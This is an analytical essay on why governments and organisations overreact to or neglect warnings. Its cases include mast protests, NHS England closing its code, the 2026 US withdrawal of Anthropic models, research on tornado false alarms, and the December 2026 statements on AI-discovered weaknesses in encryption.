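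But phone sales are weak evidence of how people felt about masts. The group pointed out that people choose whether to use a phone and benefit from it, while they have little control over a mast near their home. Most of the letters concerned masts, even though masts expose people to far less radiation than handsets do. A motion calling for stricter planning rules and precaution over masts had more support from MPs than any other of its kind at the time. A small number of people with a strong grievance can put pressure on a government even if they don't represent the country.

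Wardman and Lofstedt show that the protest reached ministers, but not that it caused the inquiry. They could not study what officials were thinking, and much of their evidence comes from interviews with protesters, who had reason to remember themselves as influential. The Department of Health was already consulting on the subject when Willis spoke. The two accounts are easier to combine than either one suggests. The residents and Willis both cited past health scandals, including the human disease linked to BSE, and that argument was most persuasive to a government that feared repeating one.

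The expert group recommended precaution because exposure below the existing limits might have subtle biological effects and too little was known to rule out harm. One recommendation was to adopt international limits on public exposure that were about five times stricter than those for workers, though the group noted that nobody had given detailed scientific evidence for the extra margin. Typical exposure from large masts was already hundreds or thousands of times below the existing British limits, so the change would have made almost no difference to people living near them. The group had much stronger evidence that using a phone while driving, which worried the public less, substantially increased the risk of an accident. Hands-free sets seemed to help very little.

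Anyone who wants to prevent an unnecessary measure has to know where the pressure for it comes from. If Burgess is right, ministers and their advisers are the people to persuade, and they need a survey of public opinion and perhaps a statement from independent scientists that would help them defend doing less. If Wardman and Lofstedt are right, it would have been better to consult the residents of Whinney Lane before the builders arrived. Convincing ministers that masts are harmless would not have been enough, because the residents would still have had a mast in the field and no say in the decision.

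The open letter against closure showed managers at NHS England that their decision was unpopular, but it did nothing for an official who expected to be blamed for a breach. Critics might have done better to find out who that official was and what would have made a narrower measure safe for them to choose.

### Which explanations fit NHS England

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the public facts show |
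|---|---|---|
| Threat rigidity | A central order, little consultation and a familiar control | Good fit, though nobody outside knows who was consulted |
| Blame avoidance | A visible precaution that nobody wants to end | Partial fit: the order set no date for reopening, but no document mentions blame |
| Imitation | Similar bodies closing their code one after another | Weak fit: Cal.com also closed its code in April, but nothing shows that NHS England copied it |
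| Availability cascade | Repetition taking the place of evidence | Weak fit: many people repeated the news about Mythos, but NHS England also had a direct report of flaws |
| Nearest control | A measure that the decision-makers can order themselves | Good fit, though nobody knows whether they also asked for money for repairs |

There is not enough public evidence to distinguish between threat rigidity, blame avoidance and use of the nearest available control as explanations. Each would lead a small group of senior engineers to order a general closure and leave it in place. In December 2025, an anonymous source described an older wish to abandon open source, which would have had the same result.

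Internal papers could help distinguish between these explanations. Drafts discussing how the press would report a breach would suggest blame avoidance, while a rejected request for repair money would suggest that the nearest available control was used. Threat rigidity would be more likely if the engineers who maintained the code had no chance to comment. An availability cascade is the least convincing as a complete explanation, because Harbuz had told NHS England about specific flaws in software it used.

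### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models. The order directed national security agencies to design a system under which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model needed special handling, according to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the department used export controls, which restrict what may go to foreign countries and people. The models returned on 1 July.

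The Brennan Center (2026) described the order as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the administration revoked public access because of security fears. Both may be correct, because a company that cannot check every user's nationality can obey a ban on foreigners only by blocking everyone.

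This case supports the nearest-control explanation better than the NHS England case does. The new oversight system was voluntary and unfinished. The administration reportedly completed it only in August and then kept it secret (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). Export controls were already available, though they are a clumsy way to deal with a model that Americans could misuse as easily as foreigners. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security, 2026), published earlier in June, had described the administration as generally preferring executive discretion to ordinary rule-making.

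The officials' motives are uncertain too. The administration had long been quarrelling with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and the order may have been partly meant to punish the company. That quarrel cannot explain why OpenAI, under pressure from the same administration, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted organisations two weeks later. But it might explain why Anthropic had to withdraw models already on sale, while OpenAI only had to delay a wider launch.

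The withdrawal interrupted the work of Anthropic's customers for 19 days. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could also slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, though a pause of less than three weeks can account for only a little of that. The possible benefit was larger than in the NHS case. Outsiders had copies of NHS code, but Anthropic ran its models on computers it controlled, so ending access stopped people from using them. However, the withdrawal could not undo anything users had already done with the models, and attackers could turn to other capable ones.

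Whether that benefit justified the disruption depends on what the department knew on 12 June. If officials had evidence that users could get round the model's safeguards and attack hospitals, a short withdrawal may well have been proportionate. If they had only a general fear of a capable model, they could have asked Anthropic to restrict its riskiest functions. The return of the models on 1 July is consistent with either explanation, since Anthropic might have fixed a real problem or officials might have found that there was none.

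How the government acted is easier to criticise. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary licensing system imposed after the fact. Like Anthropic, it supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, but not in this way. Officials may have had good reason to keep a specific weakness secret, because describing it could have helped attackers. But that does not explain why they could not say which kinds of danger justify a withdrawal, or what a company has to do to end one.

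### When swift, drastic action is justified

Governments can also wait too long, as they did over BSE. Many of the officials responsible said that they had been extremely cautious, but Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000* that policy was not genuinely precautionary and did not take proper account of the scientific evidence. Ministers who remembered BSE in 1999 were therefore right to distrust easy reassurance, even if they applied the lesson too broadly. The Royal Society warned that officials who took great care to avoid the mistakes made over BSE might make different ones in the next crisis.

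Acting quickly is easiest to justify when the harm would be permanent and the measure is easy to reverse. Suppose a hospital could take an online records service down for a week at a cost of £200,000, and that a theft of the records in that week would do £10 million of harm. If the shutdown would certainly prevent the theft, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a theft is above 2 per cent. At 4 per cent the hospital should act, even though in 24 cases out of 25 no theft would have happened anyway.

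Most of the drastic steps a sensible organisation takes against rare, permanent harm will later look unnecessary. An official who expects to be criticised for them has a reason to wait when the next warning arrives.

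## Why organisations fail to act on warnings

Fear of criticism is only one reason an organisation may not act on a warning. Suppose a hospital has still not installed an important update two months after the news about Mythos Preview. The warning may never have reached anyone who could order the update. Managers may have dismissed it as hype, or believed it but spent the money on repairing a leaking roof. They may also have ordered the update and then learned that it would stop a scanner from working. An outsider who sees only that the server is unpatched cannot tell which of these happened.

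A remedy for one of these failures may be useless for another. A more forceful warning might reach managers who missed the first, but it would confirm the suspicions of those who thought the first was exaggerated, and it would not help a hospital that has no engineer to act on it.

| What went wrong | What internal records would show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The warning did not arrive | Nobody responsible for the server received it | A named recipient and a direct route to that person |
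| Managers did not believe it | Emails or minutes dismissing the claim | Confirmation by somebody with nothing to sell |
| Managers believed it but put other work first | The update on a list, below other tasks | An owner, a deadline and time on an agenda |
| Staff could not carry out the decision | An approved order that nobody completed | Engineers, money or a repair from the supplier |

*Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) groups the reasons organisations fail to act on warnings into three categories: blind spots, denial of risk and structural impediments. A finer division is more useful for choosing a remedy, because a crowded agenda and a shortage of engineers need different treatment even if both count as structural. An organisation can also solve one problem and then run into the next.

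### Bad news on its way up

*Nothing Recedes Like Success*, by the sociologist William Freudenburg (1992), uses simple arithmetic to illustrate how large organisations lose information. Suppose the correlation between what people know about a problem and what their supervisors know is 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation with a specialist's knowledge is then 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) two levels up and about 0.08, or almost no relationship, seven levels up. Freudenburg assumed the 0.7 and did not measure it. The multiplication also works only if each manager hears from nobody except the person directly below, so it would fail if an engineer phoned the chief executive.

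Bad news may fade quickly in an organisation. Managers committed to a goal like to hear about solutions, but the available solution is often something they would rather not do. Warnings also usually concern things that might happen. If an engineer correctly reports a 30 per cent chance of failure, there is a 70 per cent chance that nothing fails and the engineer looks like an alarmist.

Freudenburg's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had objected to launching in cold weather because the rubber O-rings sealing the booster rockets might fail. NASA's top officials said they had never heard about these concerns. Freudenburg thinks this could have happened without a deliberate cover-up, since waiting for warmer weather would have put the agency further behind its launch schedule, and redesigning the seals would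 have cost much more.

News of a new AI model can reach an organisation's leaders first. In April 2026 ministers wrote directly to business leaders, so some chief executives may have heard about Mythos Preview before their engineers did. Local knowledge, such as which servers run old software and who last updated them, still has to pass up through the organisation. A board can therefore be well informed about the model without knowing the state of its own hospital's systems.

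Warnings also get lost between departments. In 1979 an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. The pilots had been briefed on one route, but the airline's navigation section then changed the destination coordinates in the aircraft's computer. According to the account Freudenburg quotes, it was nobody's job to tell the pilots. Encouraging staff to speak up would not have been enough, because nobody knew they had anything to report. A hospital faces a similar risk if one team receives vulnerability notices, another runs the servers and an outside supplier maintains the scanners.

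### Faults that people learn to tolerate

Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, explained the Challenger accident differently in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, which the designers had not expected. Engineers and managers studied the damage, found reasons to accept it and approved further launches. After repeated safe flights, they came to see the damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It can happen without anyone breaking rules or hiding evidence, and the people involved mostly followed NASA's review procedures.

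If Freudenburg is right, better communication might have saved the Challenger crew. Vaughan's account makes that less certain, because many of the people who knew about the O-ring damage had learned to accept it. Both explanations can be true. The objections raised on the evening before the launch did not reach NASA's top managers, but the damage on earlier flights had gone through repeated reviews.

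Organisations can get used to running an unpatched server. If it has missed 20 updates and nobody has broken in, its owners may reasonably conclude that the updates were less urgent than the supplier claimed. But that record comes from a time when attackers had weaker tools, so it is a poor guide to the next year if an announced AI capability is real. People who have grown used to the fault are likely to miss this.

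Political scientists who study warnings of war face a similar puzzle, which they call the gap between warning and response. In *Warning about War* (2020), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto challenge the usual explanation that leaders are unreceptive or lack the will to act. They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, which depends partly on the relationship between giver and recipient. On this view, a minister may be persuaded by an intelligence officer they know and trust, but not by a stranger with the same evidence.

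Hindsight makes failures to act on warnings look simpler than they were. After a war begins, investigators can find the report that predicted it, but ministers received that report along with others about wars that never happened. Anyone who accuses a hospital of ignoring Mythos Preview should ask how many other urgent warnings its managers received that month and how many turned out to matter.

### What false alarms do to later warnings

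Most numerical research on warning fatigue, the idea that people stop responding after too many false alarms, concerns the weather. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the area and period covered. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared parts of the United States with higher and lower shares of false alarms, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between places, expected deaths per tornado were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher, other things being equal.

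Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and the length of advance notice had effects of about the same size. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives merely by issuing more warnings and accepting more false alarms, or by issuing fewer warnings to reduce false alarms. They could not observe what people did when they heard a warning, so their study is only indirect evidence of warning fatigue.

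Researchers who asked people directly got mixed results. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people within weeks of 17 weather events. In their model, the odds that someone took protective action were about 18 per cent lower for every ten percentage points higher the county's false-alarm ratio was. Yet people's own impressions of how often false alarms occurred did not predict whether they acted. Nearly 65 per cent rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the official ratio in most of these areas was above half. False alarms seem unlikely to wear people down if they barely notice them. The response rate was only 11 per cent, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

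*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found, in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, that actual false-alarm ratios did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they took it. But the official false-alarm ratio averaged about 87 per cent for these participants, and roughly 30 per cent of them lived in counties where every recent warning had been a false alarm. Because so many participants had ratios near the maximum, the surveys were not well suited to detecting an effect.

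An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researcher decides who gets the false alarms. In an experiment described in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), students played managers deciding on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads bare cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 per cent. A computer program advised most of the students, and LeClerc varied how likely freezing had to be before the program recommended salting. The analysis covered 354 students, including a group that received no advice.

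| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salt | Nights with that advice | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Average trust, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 |

The best policy, salting at the 20 per cent threshold, gave false alarms on 29 of the 45 nights that met the threshold. Someone who judged the program by its false alarms would have preferred the 40 per cent threshold, which missed most of the freezing nights. A high rate of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that a warning system is bad when precautions are a small burden compared with the harm.

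False alarms did have an effect. Students trusted the program least at the 10 per cent setting, where their decisions had an expected cost of $1,056 a night, against $1,012 to $1,020 at the other settings. The researchers described the effect as moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. The published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), reports that cutting false alarms slightly made no significant difference to decisions or to how closely people followed the advice. Telling students the chance of freezing helped more, reducing the expected cost at the 20 per cent setting from $1,050 to $991 a night.

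These findings probably carry over best to routine security alerts, which arrive constantly and mostly concern flaws that nobody will use against the organisation receiving them. CISA estimated that only 1 per cent of federal agencies' vulnerabilities needed the fastest treatment, which suggests that staff could easily tire of a system that marks everything as urgent.

The findings from the weather studies apply much less well to announcements like Anthropic's. LeClerc's students received 60 forecasts and could learn from the results, but a hospital may hear of only a few remarkable new AI abilities in a year. It may also never find out whether a warning was false, because, as with the year 2000 problem, a quiet year could mean that the repairs worked. A tornado warning gives a place and a time, whereas Anthropic predicted that comparable abilities would soon spread but gave no date by which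 the prediction could be judged wrong. Forecasters can also calculate probabilities from long weather records, but no such record exists for abilities that no model had before. The weather studies make it plausible that repeated exaggeration would weaken later AI warnings, but the figures for tornado deaths are not a sound basis for estimating by how much.

### Companies that gain from seeming powerful

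An AI company can win customers and investors by appearing to have a powerful model, even a frightening one. Managers are right to be sceptical of what it says about itself, and they should be more sceptical of a claim the more likely the company would be to make it if it were false.

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software. The model's developer would announce this ability 90 per cent of the time if the model had it, and 60 per cent of the time if it did not, whether through exaggeration or honest error. The announcement should then raise the manager's estimate only to about 27 per cent. An independent evaluator then tests the model. The evaluator would confirm a true claim 90 per cent of the time and a false one 10 per cent of the time, so a confirmation should raise the estimate to about 77 per cent.

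These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies to Mythos Preview. For six days in April, outsiders depended largely on Anthropic and its partners for information about the model. After the AI Security Institute published its own tests, Anthropic's self-interest was no longer a good reason to doubt that the model could attack weakly defended networks. It was still a fair reason to doubt Anthropic's estimate of the consequences for economies and national security, which the Institute had not tested. A manager should therefore decide how much to discount each claim separately. Confirmation is also weaker evidence if the evaluator relies on the company's data, or might hesitate to embarrass a company that gives it early access to models.

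Kasperson and colleagues point out that distrust of experts can make people either more or less worried about a risk. One manager may suspect an AI company of inventing a danger to sell its product, while another suspects it of hiding something worse.

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, which counts against the view that claims about AI are usually hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and not by much. What they expected within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

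Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

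Todd chose which forecasts to score and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so the comparison is not a neutral sample. It also did not cover predictions about cyberattacks. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. A manager can conclude that claims about what models can do have been fairly reliable without accepting every prediction about their wider effects.

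When a predicted capability arrives late, the delay matters less to an organisation that is slow to act. Suppose a company leader says that attackers will have a certain ability in six months, and it takes 18. A hospital that needs a year to replace a vulnerable system still has to decide within six months of the warning.

### Warnings that lose to other work

Managers may accept a warning and still not act on it because other issues occupy them. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, argues that managers' actions depend on the few issues they attend to, and that their situation influences which issues those are more than their character does. The situation includes the meetings they attend, the agendas and reports in front of them, and the rules that decide who handles what.

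Ocasio draws on littering experiments by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in a place with a single piece of rubbish than in a perfectly clean one, apparently because the lone piece drew their attention to the rule against littering. Ocasio suggests that a committee meeting in a factory is likewise likely to think more about production than one meeting at headquarters. If small details of a setting can direct attention, a board may believe security is important and still neglect it because no one is responsible for it and it never appears on the agenda.

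The theory is flexible enough that an observer can explain almost any neglected issue afterwards by saying that it lacked attention. Ocasio describes it as a set of concepts and mechanisms rather than a full theory of how firms behave. Later research has tied it to measurable outcomes. *Research frontiers on the attention based view of the firm* (Joseph et al., 2024) lists as an established finding that the attention of chief executives and their teams affects how firms adapt their strategies. Such findings are not yet enough to predict which hospitals will patch their servers.

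In April 2026, ministers asked boards to discuss AI-driven attacks. On this account, they were right to ask for time on the agenda as well as concern. One discussion may not be enough, though, because servers need patching every month and the next meeting will have other urgent business.

Safety is particularly easy to postpone because it is seldom an organisation's main purpose. Freudenburg observes that companies describe their goal as producing energy "while" protecting the environment, and hardly ever as protecting the environment while producing energy. When money is short, managers protect the main activity and cut what seems peripheral. Successful prevention makes those cuts look sensible, because when no disaster happens there is no evidence of who prevented it. Freudenburg calls the result the "atrophy of vigilance".

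In March 1989 the oil tanker Exxon Valdez struck a well-charted reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude. More than 8,000 tankers had entered and left the port of Valdez over the previous dozen years without a catastrophe. Meanwhile the Coast Guard had cut its local radar staff from 60 to 36, and Alyeska, the oil companies' pipeline consortium, had disbanded its emergency response team.

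The port's safe record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even with no disasters in 8,000 passages, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval is about one disaster in every 2,700 passages, or roughly one every four years at the port's rate of traffic. The true rate was probably much lower, but the record alone could not rule out one that high. A few years without an incident on a hospital network are even weaker evidence of safety when attackers are acquiring better tools.

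An organisation can be right to put other needs ahead of a warning. If a hospital has to choose between replacing failing ventilators and updating a server that holds no patient data, it should replace the ventilators first. Skipping a worthwhile update is neglect only if the hospital could have afforded both, or if it spent the money on something less valuable.

### Decisions that nobody can carry out

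An organisation may be unable to act on even a clear and urgent warning if the equipment it needs is far away. Within hours of the Exxon Valdez spill, an Alaskan environmental official who had boarded the ship telephoned the president of Alyeska, called the spill "a bad one" and urged him to prepare aircraft with chemicals for dispersing oil. According to the sociologist Lee Clarke, some of those aircraft and chemicals were as far away as Arizona.

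At least five emergency plans were in force, and all relied on the equipment being ready and the organisations co-operating smoothly. But Freudenburg reports that there was less equipment than the required minimum and that the barge meant to carry it was in dry dock. Earlier drills had gone badly, and those responsible had apparently not acted on the results. Local fishermen did better without a plan. They found floating barriers in Norway and had them flown or shipped to Alaska to protect fish hatcheries. Freudenburg relied heavily on newspaper reports from the following weeks, when the organisations were blaming one another, so some details may be unfair to them.

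Organisations may fail to act on warnings about software flaws because they cannot make repairs quickly enough. Some open-source maintainers had to ask Anthropic to send reports of flaws more slowly. A hospital may depend on a supplier that has not yet produced a patch, and replacing an old encryption method takes years even if everyone agrees to do it. Sending such organisations another warning takes time away from repairs. A trial run is more useful, because a hospital that tries to patch an important system over a weekend will discover which supplier does not respond.

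### What organisations changed after April 2026

It is much easier to find out what organisations heard in the spring of 2026 than what they did about it. A good study would follow the same hospitals, banks and ministries from before 7 April until well afterwards. It would record how many days they took to install important patches, how much they spent on security and what their boards decided.

The official and company figures that received most attention are poor measures of how patching times, budgets or board decisions changed after the announcements, so they do not show whether neglect was common or rare. Anthropic's count of patches in May covers the work of software developers, not of the organisations that have to install the patches. CISA's figures for federal agencies sort vulnerabilities by urgency and do not show whether the agencies patched faster. The counts of missing NHS repositories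 record a lot of activity, but not how quickly anyone fixed the services behind them.

In the British government's 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey, 27 per cent of businesses had a board member responsible for cyber security, down from 38 per cent in 2021. The last interviews for the 2025 edition took place in 2024, so these figures provide a baseline for how attentive boards were long before Mythos Preview. Even if a later edition finds a sharp rise, Mythos may not be the cause, because ministers, regulators and ordinary criminals were also giving boards reasons to pay attention.

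These surveys also depend on people knowing what their organisation does. Trainor and colleagues found that households greatly underestimated the number of false alarms in their own county, and a director asked about patching may be no better informed. Companies that sell security products also have a reason to ask questions that make their customers look unprepared. Records from the machines are better evidence than surveys. Researchers can scan the internet each day after a patch appears and count the servers that still run the old version. Such scans miss most of the equipment inside a hospital's private network, and they don't show whether a server is unpatched because nobody heard the warning or because nobody was free to act on it.

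## The encryption warnings of December 2026

Between 30 November and 6 December 2026, companies, agencies and cryptographers issued about ten statements on AI and encryption. Some seemed to contradict others, and the people who knew the most important facts kept them secret. Organisations that wanted to follow official advice therefore found it unusually hard to work out what it was.

The statements concerned two families of encryption. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography protect web traffic, online banking and card payments, but a large enough quantum computer could break both, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been publishing post-quantum replacements since 2024. The main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key. ML-DSA produces digital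 signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from the right sender.

### The sequence of statements

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published papers reporting that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of lattice behind both new standards. The company had sent the results to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, so an independent opinion appeared the same day. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) called the scale of the attack "galactic". The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks on those standards need vastly less computation and are still infeasible in practice.

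The attack matters mainly for theory. Enlarging each component of these lattices would increase their resistance to quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead gain strength by adding more components of a fixed size. The group expected somebody to improve the attack soon, but still advised organisations to keep switching from the older methods, because a quantum computer could break those with far less effort.

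According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), Anthropic also saw no "practical, real-world consequences" for current systems, though it said the results lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of lattice. The NCSC judged that a practical attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer", according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026). Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to keep to the existing timelines. Woollacott's article, published on 2 December, added that rumours of a break in RSA were no reason to change plans either.

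The same day, the NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but named neither the companies nor the systems. In a joint statement, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and CISA said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, called on organisations to migrate "as soon as possible" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

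The NCSC responded to the American advisory by recommending "urgent action in line with NCSC timelines". This sounded stronger than its earlier advice, but the dates were the same.

Whitehouse briefed journalists on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he described the discovery as "new" and "valid", said it concerned algorithms in use, and called it "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Organisations still had until the end of 2030 to migrate their highest-priority systems, but he warned that the NCSC's deadlines "aren't optional".

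American dates were less settled. An executive order of June 2026 had given agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, until 2031 to replace those systems' signatures and until 2035 to finish everything else. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST said late on 3 December that it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older methods. NIST also told organisations to speed up, and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

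On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that they had made the discoveries behind the NSA's warning. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the mathematics, were unrelated to the lattice papers and were not "an immediate threat to the public". A US official told Axios, "The world is not ending." Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, described the statements as an effort to avoid repeating the confusion of the preceding days.

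A day later, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government and the companies had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. By this account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is more alarming than anything the companies said in public, but it doesn't contradict them, because a threat that depends on an enormous amount of computing may be real without being immediate.

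### How all of this can be true

The NCSC's first statement and the NSA's warning seem to contradict each other largely because they were about different algorithms. The NCSC described an impractical attack on lattices, the basis of the new standards, while the NSA warned of weaknesses in older methods that people already use. An organisation could accept both and conclude that it should keep moving from the old methods to the new.

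The speakers also had different audiences, and the same weakness can be serious for a military network but almost irrelevant to an online shopper. The NSA was advising those who run or supply classified and military networks, whose opponents are foreign intelligence services with large computers and the ability to wait a long time for results. Whitehouse was partly addressing the public. He expected the discovery to remain "the domain of national security", out of criminals' reach, and said people generally need not worry about their bank accounts.

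The word "immediate" also caused trouble, because the NSA used it to mean that work should start now, while in the joint statement it described when harm might come. A danger years away can justify starting now, because migration is slow and, as the NSA warned, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later.

Suppose a contractor needs three years to replace its encryption, and its designs must stay secret for 20 years. Designs it sends at the end of the third year must be safe until year 23, so an attack that becomes practical before then will expose designs that should still be secret. A shop that can switch in one year, and whose order records must stay secret for only one year, needs to worry only about attacks in the next two years. Both can believe there is no immediate threat, but only the contractor has much reason to hurry.

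Denying an "immediate and widespread" threat is also a weaker assurance than it sounds. There could still be an immediate threat to a few people, or a later one to everybody. Whitehouse went further than the Americans when he said simply that there was no immediate threat.

Nobody has surveyed the people who read these statements, so the table gives natural misreadings, not observed ones.

| The only statement a manager saw | Likely mistake | Direction |
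|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lattice research, 30 November | The new standards are unsafe, so we should wait for better ones | Neglect |
| The NCSC's reply to that research | Nothing has changed | Neglect |
| The NSA's warning, 2 December | Attackers can read our traffic now, so we must replace everything this month | Overreaction |
| The joint US statement, 2 December | There is no threat, so the project can wait | Neglect |
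| The NCSC's briefing, 3 December | The deadline is the end of 2030, so we can start in 2029 | Neglect |
| The statement by Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | We must also finish by the middle of 2027 | Overreaction |

Waiting for better standards would be the most perverse of these mistakes, since the organisation would keep using the methods that worried the NSA. Some news coverage encouraged it. The headline of *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough* (Shao, 2026) put the lattice research next to the NSA's warning. That pointed to the wrong discovery, although readers learned three days later that Anthropic was one of the companies behind the warning. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hale, 2026), on a site for industrial security staff, presented the NSA's notice as a sign that quantum computing had already arrived. The discoveries came from AI research, and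 experts cited by Matishak and Martin thought quantum computers were still years from use outside laboratories.

Accounts differed slightly even on the British deadline. Martin gave it as the end of 2030, and Woollacott as 2031. A project manager who took "2031" to mean December 2031 would finish a year late.

### What people did in the first few days

Investors reacted fastest. Bitcoin had fallen to a two-year low by 3 December, according to Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve to prove who owns the coins, and the methods that the NSA told operators to remove included some used in cryptocurrencies. The price alone cannot show whether traders panicked over a headline or read the guidance carefully and concluded that the coins were worth less. Either way, the fall is a ripple effect and poor evidence of how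 hospitals or ministries responded.

Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. This decision deserves more attention than most of what the companies wrote, because they know the details and migration is expensive. Their date is at least three and a half years earlier than the NCSC's deadline for priority systems. But they are obvious targets for foreign spies and employ many engineers, so a council or a hospital cannot infer its own deadline from theirs. So far, they have also only announced the plan.

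Alejandro Montblanch, HSBC's director of quantum security, told a conference in Amsterdam on 3 December that the bank was already taking the measures the NSA recommended and saw a chance to speed them up, according to The Straits Times' *'Don't panic'* (2026). On this account, the warning changed the pace of HSBC's plan but not its content, which is what a proportionate response would look like. However, he gave no figures, and a bank is unlikely to send a speaker to a conference to describe a programme that is going badly.

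At the same event, a speaker asked people to raise their hands if their organisation had an emergency plan in case AI broke RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, and nobody did. This is very weak evidence that organisations are unprepared, because the report does not include the number of people in the room, some may have been unwilling to describe their defences in public, and an organisation can have a sound migration plan without a separate emergency plan. It is still a little worrying, because people who attend a conference on post-quantum cryptography are probably better prepared than most.

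Like the other consultants there, Antti Ropponen of IBM had services to sell. He said that talk of AI threats had recently pushed post-quantum cryptography down to third or fourth on executives' lists of priorities. If he was right, earlier alarms about AI had been delaying the upgrade that the newest alarm called for.

### The dispute over secrecy

Researchers can publish an ordinary software flaw once a patch is out, but a weakness in the mathematics of encryption takes years to repair. Anyone who published the method in December 2026 would have given attackers all that time to use it. Intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the companies' work and build on it, according to VandeHei. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using AI on problems that might break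 cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

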